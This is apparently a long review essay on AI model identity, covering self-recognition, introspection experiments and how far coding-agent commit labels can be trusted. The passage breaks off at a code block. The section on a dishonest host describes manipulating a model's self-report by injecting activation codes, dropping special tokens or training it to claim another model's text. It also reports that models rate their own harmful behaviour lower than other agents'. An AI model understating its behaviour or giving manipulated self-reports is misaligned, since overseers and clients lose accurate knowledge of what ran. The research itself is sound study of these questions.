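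The persona study tested whether models had absorbed Claude's character from Claude's answers. If they had, the prompt "You are Claude" should make them behave more like Claude. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave uncensored answers on topics sensitive in China 85% of the time with this prompt, up from 17%. But prompts that only placed its developer in the West also raised the share, to between 62% and 81%. GLM also lied less when told it was Claude, but a plain "helpful assistant" prompt had much the same effect.

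Writing style separates Claude from other models better. The researchers counted a few habits in answers to their deception scenarios, in per cent of responses:

| Habit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM | GLM as "Claude" | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 as "Claude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 12 | 42 | 11 | 11 |
| "genuinely" | 92 | 28 | 69 | 56 | 48 |
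| "I appreciate" | 1 | 11 | 61 | 21 | 23 |
| Long dashes | 0 | 54 | 93 | 95 | 92 |

GLM picked up some of Claude's habits under the Claude name, but it also used "I appreciate" and long dashes far more than the real Sonnet did. That looks like a stereotype of Claude, which GLM could have learned from Claude's answers or from descriptions of them. Kimi K3, which had called itself Claude unprompted, hardly changed. The researchers picked these habits by hand, so the comparison is only suggestive.

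The rate of wrong names also depends on how much identity training the developer does afterwards. In Krishna and Jain's tests, direct false statements fell from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest stronger identity training as a possible reason, but describe their results as correlations, not concrete evidence of distillation. The persona study adds that many developers have probably trained their models to reject the name ChatGPT. A model that learned a great deal from ChatGPT could therefore still be more likely to call itself Claude.

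If a model consistently gives another model's name, that is fair evidence that the other model's answers, or a lot of text about it, got into the training data. It is weak evidence that anyone put them there on purpose, and weaker still that the two models share weights. Records of the copying would be much better evidence. The March survey recounts Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is an interested party, but its accusation rests on account activity that an auditor could examine. A model that gives its correct name may still have been trained on another model's answers. As a commenter on the persona study pointed out, anyone who trains on Claude's answers can first replace "Claude" with the name of their own model.

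## Experiments on whether a model can detect its own identity from the inside

The names models gave in those experiments came from training text or from the prompt. A model with neither source would need other evidence of what it is. It might recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or detect something about the computation that produces its answers. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, usually without asking the model for its name.

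### Recognising its own text

Suppose a client shows larch-4.1 two patches and the model can pick out the one it wrote. The model couldn't learn its name from that alone. But if the client also showed it text labelled "larch-4.1", it could in principle recognise the style as its own and infer that the label applied to itself.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and was asked, for each one, whether it had written the text and, separately, which of the ten models had. On the first question, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, because only one text in ten was the model's own. On the second question,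 they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%.

Answers to the second question named a GPT or Claude model 94.0% of the time for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 correctly claimed its own texts, but this is weak evidence of recognition, because the models chose GPT-4.1 unusually often whoever the author was. At least half of the models never named themselves. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing to the GPT and Claude families. GPT-5 once ruled out "gpt-5" in its reasoning because it "isn't released yet". This error comes from the same gap in training data that leads models to get their version wrong.

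Earlier results had been more positive. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, recount that GPT-4 could tell its own text from human text, and that a small Llama model could pick out its own text when paired with text from a comparable model. The Llama result weakened once the texts were of similar length. To find out why the studies disagreed, St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models, varying the number of texts shown (one or two), where the text appeared (in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply), and the type of text (a summary, a conversation, an answer to a safety question or computer code).

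Models generally did better with two texts side by side, where they could compare styles directly, than with a single text, where they had to rely on whatever they retain about their own style. Bai and colleagues' ten-way choice is harder still, because it also requires some knowledge of how nine other models write. The source of the other text matters too, because models from different companies often learn from similar data and so may write more like each other than like a person.

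A model shown two texts can also take a shortcut and claim the better one as its own. St. Amand and colleagues measured differences in quality with Elo scores, ratings that a public leaderboard computes from people's votes between pairs of answers. When both texts were in the user's message, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it had over its rival. Models were almost always right against much weaker rivals and fell below chance against stronger ones. A model that recognised its own style should still beat chance when the other text is better. The researchers also asked models which text was better, and those that chose their own more often also scored higher on recognition.

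Quality doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy. In the same format, estimated accuracy against an equally rated rival was above chance for 21 of 23 model set-ups. But St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for the length or correctness of the texts, so another shortcut could explain some of that accuracy.

The researchers trained three smaller models on labelled examples in one format, and the models' recognition generally improved in other formats too. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to claim text that a Qwen model had written. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's answers 1.14 positions higher on average than before this training. Whoever trains a model can therefore influence which text it claims as its own.

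### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, can hold information that its answers don't show. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise news articles in a sentence or two. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to tell its own summaries from human ones. Given one of each, the classifier would score the model's own summary higher more than 98% of the time, even without seeing the article. Because people wrote all the other summaries, the classifier may have detected machine writing in general rather than the model's own.

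Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was most certain of the next word when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and largest in those with about 70 billion.

This signal doesn't seem to affect what a model reports. Asvin G. and Lindsey sometimes wrote the first few words of a Llama model's answer themselves, then asked the model whether anyone had done so. The model was often right, but it relied on comparing the answer with a topic it had already chosen while reading the question, rather than on this signal. By replacing the activations stored from the question, the researchers could make the model deny writing an answer it had written entirely by itself.

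Some models also have an internal mark for text in their own role in a conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found one in 13 of 25 open-weight models, but the mark can also appear on text the model did not write. If a fallback model writes some replies before the main model resumes, all the earlier replies appear in the same role, so the mark would not show which model wrote each one.

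### Predicting its own behaviour

A model might also identify itself by its habits. Developers publish test results for their models, so a model that could say how often it gives in to pressure, for example, might recognise which results are its own. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can describe themselves this accurately. They measured the behaviour of nine models from six companies on nine benchmarks, which covered behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. They tested three of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of twelve set-ups.

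In one benchmark, a user objects to a correct answer, and the researchers record how often the model abandons it in each exam subject. They then asked the models to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which gave no indication of where it was most likely to give in. Simply averaging the other models' rates ranked the subjects better, with a correlation of 0.37. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.) The averages over all nine benchmarks show a similar pattern:

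| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

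A model's predictions from the exact questions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27), so they would be little help in identifying which model was answering. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, because on the benchmarks about following a policy as an agent, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model.

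The largest models did not do detectably better than the small ones, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training.

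*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. Using a benchmark called Introspect-Bench, it reports that leading models have access to their own tendencies that an outside observer lacks. Both findings could be right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation for a prompt contains the model's response to that prompt, but no single computation contains its average behaviour across hundreds of situations. A model might therefore predict its next answer quite well and still describe its general character badly.

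### Reporting internal states

Claims about a current internal state are easier to check, because an experimenter can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of the concept "dust". Lindsey then added this representation to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

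Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such a model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nothing was injected into its activations. Four open-weight models frequently reported an injection in these trials too. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's models, which outsiders can't modify, so Opus 4.1 might have done better. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did about as well, so the models could have predicted the labels from the input alone.

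Even a reliable ability of this kind wouldn't tell a model its version number. Lindsey requires that a report depend on the state it describes, and gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a "transformer-based language model" only because its training included the phrase. A correct version number is usually a memorised phrase too, and no pattern of activations means "4.1" unless training links it to those characters. "Dust" is different, because a model has read about dust in many contexts and has a representation of it to detect. larch-4.1 also can't compare its activations with larch-4.0's, because it has no access to them. It would need an accurate account of its own habits and a list of how each version behaves to infer its version from those habits.

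A model might more plausibly detect its own numerical precision, because lowering it (quantisation) changes the computation. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four open-weight models about their precision and condition in 240 wordings. The answers were much the same at 16 and 8 bits. Some changed at 4 bits, but not consistently.

A simple classifier that read the models' activations could nevertheless tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from the first quantised layer. Given only the text each version produced, it was right less than 40% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on to connect this internal signal to the model's answer. It reached 100% accuracy for the quantisation method used in training, but 8-bit models quantised with other methods reported 16 bits, because the add-on had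 learned the traces of one method rather than a general sign of lower precision.

### Building a sense of precision

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, designed a signal for the model to read instead of relying on accidental traces. They modified two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Using llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, they ran them in nine number formats, from 32-bit floating point down to 2-bit integers. The unmodified models named the right format in 11.5% of trials, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing.

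The 32-bit format fp32 and the 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16 are especially hard to tell apart. The developers released both models in bf16, and converting the weights to the other two formats leaves them practically unchanged, so the three versions differ almost entirely in their arithmetic.

The design starts with a special token that the software inserts near the beginning of every conversation. A model converts each token into a row of numbers, and Dai and Fan chose this row so that each format would round it differently. Two simplified values show how this can work:

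| Original value | In fp32 | In fp16 | In bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1/8192 | kept | rounded to 1 | rounded to 1 |
| 1 + 1/512 | kept | kept | rounded to 1 |

The pair of results differs in each column, so it identifies the format. Other values in the row separate the integer formats. The processor's arithmetic adds to these differences, and on the main test machine it accounted for most of the gap between fp32 and fp16.

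Some of the differences are as small as one part in a thousand, and the question about precision may come much later in the conversation. Dai and Fan therefore added an attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. They set its weights by hand so that it converts the rounding pattern at the special token into one of nine clearly separated codes, each made of eight numbers, and passes that code to every later token.

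Finally, 256 added neurons in each of 24 later layers turn the code into an answer such as "Precision: bf16". Dai and Fan trained only these neurons. In half of the training examples about precision, they ran the model in one format, supplied the code for another, and set the code's format as the correct answer, so the neurons had to rely on the code. Without these mismatched examples, the neurons learned incidental traces of the training simulator and misreported three of the nine formats in the real program.

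When choosing among nine labels, the finished Qwen model named its format correctly in 99.9% of 3,128 trials, and the Llama model in 98.9%. The trials covered six languages and included questions asked after long documents. When it could answer freely, Qwen gave the right format 86% of the time and usually gave no format otherwise. A version with trained added neurons but without the special token and the attention head was only 61% accurate on a smaller set of questions. Neither model's score on a mathematics test changed significantly.

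To check that the answers depended on the code, Dai and Fan first removed it, using retrained copies of both models. Correct answers fell from 216 out of 216 to 71 for Qwen and 58 for Llama. The models could still name some of the coarsest formats, which leave strong traces of their own. When Dai and Fan instead replaced the code with another format's, the answer followed the replacement in 86% to 87% of the trials that didn't involve the 2-bit format. Models running in the 2-bit format followed no replacement, and Qwen running in other formats didn't follow the 2-bit code. The reports meet Lindsey's requirement because changing the signal changes the answer.

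The sense is much less reliable outside the conditions of its training. Dai and Fan trained it for the arithmetic of one type of processor, ARM, and then ran the same models on other hardware. The table gives the correct answers out of 216:

| Hardware | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| ARM processor | 216 | 212 |
| x86 processor | 165 | 164 |
| Nvidia graphics card | 123 | 168 |
| Apple graphics processor | 96 | 116 |

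Training a Qwen model on the codes from both the ARM processor and the Nvidia card raised its score on the card to 209. But training could not teach it to tell fp32 from fp16 on the Apple graphics processor, because llama.cpp computes the two identically there.

Models can also misidentify a mix of formats across layers, which is common in the files people download. With Q4_K_M, a popular mix of mostly 4-bit weights, one Qwen model answered "bf16" in all eight trials. A second Qwen model, trained with the same recipe, mostly answered "q4_K", the name of the main 4-bit format. The models usually misnamed formats absent from training too. They could not answer that they were unsure, so a user would see "bf16", with no sign of doubt, for a model running at about a quarter of that precision.

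To report a fact about itself accurately, a model therefore needs a signal that varies with that fact, and training that connects the signal to the right words. It needs such a signal to report its numerical precision because the same model can run in many formats. It doesn't need one to report its name, because the name stays the same as long as the weights do and a developer can train the model to give it. The system prompt can usually override the trained name, however.

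A model that can sense its own numerical precision could still help an honest operator. On Apple's graphics processor, llama.cpp multiplies the numbers in an fp32 file at half precision. A harness that logs "fp32" would correctly record the file's format but not the precision used to run it. The code inside the model follows the arithmetic, so a properly calibrated model could reveal the discrepancy.

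### Whether a host could fake the report

A dishonest host controls the prompt, the weights, the activations and the text it sends back. The easiest way to fake the report is to replace "q4_K" with "fp32" in the reply. The host could also run a model without the added parts and tell it in the system prompt to answer "fp32".

Dai and Fan's tests suggest other ways to mislead a model about its format. Leaving out the special token reduced correct answers to 31 out of 216 for Qwen and 48 for Llama, and the models often named a wrong format instead of giving no answer. A host could also add the code for fp32 to the activations of an 8-bit model, as the researchers did when they replaced one code with another. They write that the sense "can be deceived, confused and redirected".

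A model's recognition of its own writing is open to similar manipulation. A host could train a cheaper model to claim larch-4.1's writing as its own, as St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS to do with Qwen's. Lindsey placed the word "bread" in one of Claude's replies, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude described the word as intentional.

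To prevent this, the developer of larch-4.1 might train it to give a secret reply that no other model would give, but a host could still pass the test by relaying suspected test questions to the genuine model. A client who distrusts the host therefore needs evidence from ordinary work, such as a comparison of the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

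## Measurements of public code: how complete and accurate agent labels are

Coding agents do much of their work in public projects on GitHub and similar sites. The labels on their commits and pull requests are the largest body of declared provenance that outsiders can study. These labels can be judged on precision, the share of labelled work that really involved the agent, and on completeness (or recall), the share of agent work that has a label. Precision is easier to measure because researchers can check a sample of labelled commits, but they can't find unlabelled agent work by searching for labels.

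### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million git repositories. They looked for four kinds of trace and checked 495 matches by hand:

| Trace | Example | Correct matches, October 2025 data | Correct matches, April 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Devin's own account as author | 100% | 100% |
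| Message signature | "Generated with Claude Code", or a co-author trailer | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | A developer's name followed by "(aider)" | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | A file called CLAUDE.md | not checked | 92.0% |

Some of the wrong matches were people whose first name is Claude. A configuration file is weaker evidence than the other traces, because it shows only that someone set up an agent. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit with a Claude signature.

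Estimates of how much agents do vary widely by method. In the October 2025 data, searching for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits. Adding message signatures raised the total to 850,157, so a study that relied on the account alone would have missed almost 97% of them. The count also depends on the exact search pattern. The first pattern for Replit, a service that builds apps with AI, matched four commits in the same data, and a corrected one matched 312,705.

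Pull requests give another picture again. AIDev, a public dataset that many studies of coding agents use, lists 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Khosravani and Mockus compared it with their own commit counts:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
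| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

AIDev's pull requests end in July 2025, a few months before the commits do, but that explains little of the difference. Over the same months, the census found 7,102 repositories using Claude Code and AIDev found 1,915. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the pattern to how people use each agent. Codex and Cursor often work in the cloud and open pull requests. Projects then squash-merge these, combining all the commits into one with a new description, which can remove the agent's name. Claude Code mostly commits directly from a developer's computer.

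Whether a study counts pull requests or commits also affects what agents seem to be used for. New features made up 45% of Devin's classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

Even the combined count is a minimum. The census shows no Cursor commits because it looked for a suffix that Cursor doesn't add to the author's name. A GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues in October 2025 returned about 206,000 commits with "cursor" as an author or co-author. The census found about 1.7 million Claude Code commits up to April 2026, while *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected nearly 7.8 million from GitHub over 13 months. The census leaves out copies of projects, and its archive lags behind GitHub, which may account for part of the gap.

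### Labels that match the wrong thing

The best precision figure comes from *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). Hora and Robbes searched the author and co-author fields of commits for names such as "claude", "cursor" and "copilot", and found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. They read 500 of these and all were correct matches, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.6%. But they searched only repositories that contained an agent's configuration files, where a co-author called Claude is much more likely to be the agent than a person.

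Without such a filter, one person can cause many errors. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for agent traces in the commits cited by GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities. It found 498 advisories with a match and rejected 29 after a manual check. All 29 came from two human contributors named Devin, 28 of them from the same person.

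Searching the whole commit message for a product's name works much less well. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mentioned an AI tool. Of these, 31% credited the tool with some of the work, and another 68% only mentioned it, as in "add Copilot support".

Stricter rules avoid such errors but discard real agent work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) started with 4,563,819 pull requests that a loose search had linked to an agent. It then kept only those with a signature in the text or an account that the agent's maker controls, which removed 38%. Nearly all of the removed pull requests had matched only through a branch name such as "codex/". Anyone can choose such a name, but Codex uses "codex/" by default, so many of them were probably real agent work.

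In all these checks, a match is correct if the text actually names the agent, so a false "Co-authored-by: Claude" line typed by a person would pass. Segal and colleagues therefore call every signal a "declaration" rather than verified authorship.

### Agent work without a label

Researchers can measure how complete agent labels are only when they know which work came from agents. They know this for one project in which language models translated a mathematical proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that language-model sessions produced all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) carry an agent's account name or co-author trailer. A researcher relying on labels would have counted the other 1,990 as human. The labels are missing because early sessions ran on the researchers' own computers under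 the git identity already set up there, and the team configured agent names only later, not because anyone tried to hide the agents' work.

Other developers remove labels deliberately. *Agentic Much?* (2026), by Robbes and colleagues, describes projects with long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign its commits, and one with an automated job that deletes Codex's labels. Many developers probably review an agent's changes and commit them by hand. Product defaults also affect the count, and Microsoft changed VS Code's default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

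Label rates partly depend on contributors' habits and project rules. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compared disclosure of AI use in 19 scientific projects, 11 in quantum computing and 8 mainstream. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream project. All the mainstream projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

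Because labels are missing, research datasets also count some agent-assisted work as human. AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests marked as human for comparison. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) searched them for agent trailers, links to agent sessions and similar signs, and 334 (5.0%) had at least one. The true share of agent-assisted work is probably higher, because the search could not detect agent use that left no such sign.

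### Detecting agents from the work itself

If labels are missing, a detector might recognise an agent from its style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. They came from three 15-month periods: before AI coding assistants, after assistants but before agents, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were widely available. The last period contained about 170,000 commits with a recognised label from Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google's Jules. The researchers counted a commit as human if it had no recognised AI label and didn't come from a known bot.

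They then removed the lines that credited an agent, replaced remaining tool names with a placeholder, and trained detectors to distinguish agent commits from human commits from the same period. They tested each detector on repositories left out of its training data.

The main measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best detector, which weighted the words in each commit's message and code changes, reached 0.859. A detector using 32 measurements, such as message length and the number of files changed, reached 0.792. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given 16 examples and no special training, reached 0.802 on a smaller sample.

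Much of the signal came from length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. A detector given only the size of the message and the change did about as well as the one with 32 measurements. When Horikawa and colleagues paired each agent commit with a human commit of similar size from the same repository, month and programming language, the AUC of the 32-measurement detector for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, little better than guessing. An agent, or a person using one, could therefore avoid most detection by writing shorter messages.

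The detectors also did poorly on agents that were not in their training data. When the researchers excluded every repository where Claude Code appeared from training, the word-based detector reached an AUC of only 0.524 on Claude Code's commits. The 32-measurement detector did better, at 0.702, but it flagged only 0.5% of those commits because its threshold, which the researchers had set using the other agents, was far too high. AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Jules were higher, at 0.893 or more, but were based on few commits.

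Performance also changed over time. A detector trained on June 2025 data and not retrained had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. During the dip, fewer Copilot commits contained the line "Initial plan", which Copilot's workflow often adds. Someone using the detector to track Copilot's popularity might have mistaken this template change for a fall in use.

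### Why most flagged commits have no label

An AUC of 0.859 sounds good, but only 5.9% of the test commits had an agent label. At the threshold the researchers chose, the best detector caught 49.7% of those and had a precision of 0.332. Out of 10,000 commits, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known agent label | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| No known agent label | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
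| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector flags only about 6% of unlabelled commits, but unlabelled commits outnumber labelled ones 16 to 1, so they make up about two-thirds of its flags (590 of 883). If half of all commits came from agents, the same error rates would give a precision of about 89%. Flagging only the highest-scoring commits doesn't help much. Of the 1% of commits that the 32-measurement detector scored highest, only 31.6% had an agent label.

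These 590 flags aren't all mistakes, because an unlabelled commit may still be an agent's work. Codex is a likely source of such commits. Horikawa and colleagues left it out because their rules couldn't identify its commits, so those without a recognised signature probably ended up in the human group. If the 5.0% from AIDev applied here, agents would have written 470 of the 9,410 unlabelled commits. If the detector flagged half of those, about 234 of the 590 apparent false alarms would be correct, and the real precision would be about 60%.

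That calculation assumes that people who hide agent use leave the same style in their commits as people who disclose it, which is doubtful because someone who removes the trailer may also rewrite the message. The labels can also overstate agent use, since a squash-merged commit may credit an agent for work that was mostly a person's. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way these errors bias their results overall. A maintainer could reasonably use the detector to choose which commits to look at first, but a flag alone is not enough to accuse a contributor of hiding AI use.

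### Choosing among known agents

Two other studies report much higher scores. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 AIDev pull requests and reported an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 97.2%. Every pull request came from one of five agents, and the classifier only had to choose which one. The data included no human work, so the classifier had no "none of these" option.

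The average also combines very different results for different agents. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. Claude Code wrote only 458 of them, and the classifier recognised 57% of those.

In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed product names, links and trailers before training and still got an F1 of 0.96 on the same task of choosing among five agents. The F1 fell to 0.84 when each agent counted equally. As in *Agent or Human?*, nearly all the signal came from the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code.

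Claude Code again had the worst result. AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests by the trailer the tool adds, so a classifier that can read the trailer is partly given the label it is meant to predict. In a text-only version, removing all the markers lowered Claude Code's F1 from 0.717 to 0.446. For Codex and Copilot, it lowered F1 by less than 0.02.

*AgenTag* also tested how well agents can be told apart from humans, using equal numbers of each, and reached an F1 of 0.89. The best detector in *Agent or Human?* had a precision of only 0.332, but most of the difference may come from the proportion of agents in each test. A detector that is right 89% of the time about both groups would have a precision of about 0.34 if only 5.9% of pull requests came from agents. The two studies also aren't directly comparable because pull requests contain more text than single commits.

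### Whether the named model is the one that ran

None of these measurements shows whether a label names the right model version. Most public records name only the product, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that one product may run several models. Some labels do name a version, such as the roughly 11,200 commits crediting Gemini 2.5 Pro that Robbes and colleagues found. *Agentic Delegation* also recorded identifiers such as "claude-opus-4" from Claude's trailers, though only to describe its data. Even among the 500 commits that Hora and Robbes checked by hand, one that credited Claude Opus for Claude Sonnet's work would have counted as a correct match.

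Style detectors are unlikely to settle the question, because some of the habits they rely on come from the harness, not the model. Copilot's "Initial plan" line, for example, comes from its workflow and could stay the same if GitHub changed the model. Tests that fingerprint model services can't be used on a finished commit, because they work by sending chosen prompts to the service.

Checking the version would require a separate record of the session. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students in a university course who had to name the agent and model in every commit and save a record of every session. The students attributed 795 commits to agents, but only 48% of these fell within two hours of a recorded session. Three pairs recorded no sessions, and another rewrote its project's history to make its specifications look older than they were. Labels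 without a matching session may still be accurate. Even where the times match, confirming the model name would require comparing the commit's trailer with the model listed in the session's own log or, preferably, in the provider's.

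## Documented incidents in which a label was wrong, missing or withdrawn

Outsiders can rarely compare a label with a record of what happened, but sometimes they can check it against a user's memory, intercepted network traffic or leaked code.

### Copilot as co-author of human work

Copilot is the AI assistant built into VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In March 2026 the editor gained a setting, `git.addAICoAuthor`, that can add the trailer "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits that contain AI-generated code. Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) lists three values for it. The default, "off", adds nothing. "chatAndAgent" adds the trailer for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode, and "all" also adds it for inline completions, the short suggestions that appear while a developer types.

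According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, VS Code team member Dmitriy Vasyura merged a pull request on 16 April that changed the default from "off" to "all". Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, had submitted it. Users of version 1.117 then began to find Copilot credited for work they considered their own. One of them, adithyassekhar, reported in *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author* that they had not used Copilot at all, but later traced the co-author trailer to an inline suggestion that had corrected a typo in a changelog. Another user in the thread got the trailer after a completion changed one variable name. A third tested this and found that VS Code added no trailer if completions were off or unused.

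These labels were correct by the setting's own definition, but they would mislead most readers. Suppose an agent writes 100 out of 1,000 commits, and inline completions supply a word or two in another 500. The "chatAndAgent" setting would label only the agent's 100 commits, while the "all" setting would label 600, of which the agent wrote a sixth.

Other labels were false. It's FOSS describes developers who got the trailer even though they had turned off VS Code's AI features. Microsoft's fix supports their accounts, because It's FOSS reports that it restored the "off" default and corrected a detection error that had credited Copilot when nobody had used it. User reports alone would be weak evidence, since completions are easy to forget, as adithyassekhar's first report shows.

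Developers had little chance to catch the mistake because VS Code added the trailer after they had finished the commit message, so it never appeared in the message editor. adithyassekhar noticed it only after the commit was in a pull request.

Press accounts differ on what the default was and whether Microsoft announced the change. It's FOSS reports that the change came without a release note. Yet the notes for version 1.118 from Visual Studio Code (2026) include a paragraph headed "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default", though the highlights at the top of the page leave it out. And when the German technology site heise's *WTF* tested version 1.118, it found the default set to "chatAndAgent", not "all". The accounts fit together if Microsoft shipped the broad default unannounced and then narrowed it in the next release:

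| Version | Released | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | March 2026 | off |
| 1.117 | April 2026 | all |
| 1.118 | 29 April 2026 | chatAndAgent |
| 1.119 | 6 May 2026 | off |

Visual Studio Code didn't announce the return to "off" either. The notes for version 1.119 (Visual Studio Code, 2026) omit it, but they describe a new badge that shows which model wrote each response from two of the editor's agents. So the editor had the model's name for each of those responses, but the trailer credited only "Copilot".

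Vasyura apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation", denied any ill intent and explained that some customers expect labels on AI-generated code. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Vasyura confirmed in a separate comment that testing had caught the bug and the feature shipped anyway, which is hard to reconcile with an apology for too little testing. Some users suspected that Microsoft wanted to inflate Copilot's apparent popularity, but their only evidence was that the company would benefit. Vasyura described the labels on purely human work as honest errors, but counting a single accepted completion as co-authorship was a deliberate choice.

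A false trailer can harm the person whose commit carries it. A user quoted by Windows Central worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their employer had not approved. False trailers are also awkward to remove, because Git computes a commit's identifier partly from its message, so editing the message changes the identifier of that commit and of every commit built on it. A project hosted by 3GPP, the organisation that writes mobile network standards, opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to correct a single commit. Many projects will probably leave the false trailers in place.

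Counts of Copilot trailers from these weeks will therefore include some human work. The episode may also have contributed to the May 2026 dip in Horikawa and colleagues' detector for Copilot commits, because human commits with a Copilot trailer would be hard for the detector to recognise and would lower the share of Copilot commits containing "Initial plan". The match in dates is only suggestive.

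### Composer 2 and its unnamed base model

In March 2026, Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, and presented it as the second generation of its own model. Cursor named no other company's work in the announcement, but it had built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* credits the discovery to a developer who posts as Fynn. Fynn set up a proxy, a program that passes network traffic along and lets its owner read it, and sent Cursor's requests through it. One request contained this model identifier:

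```
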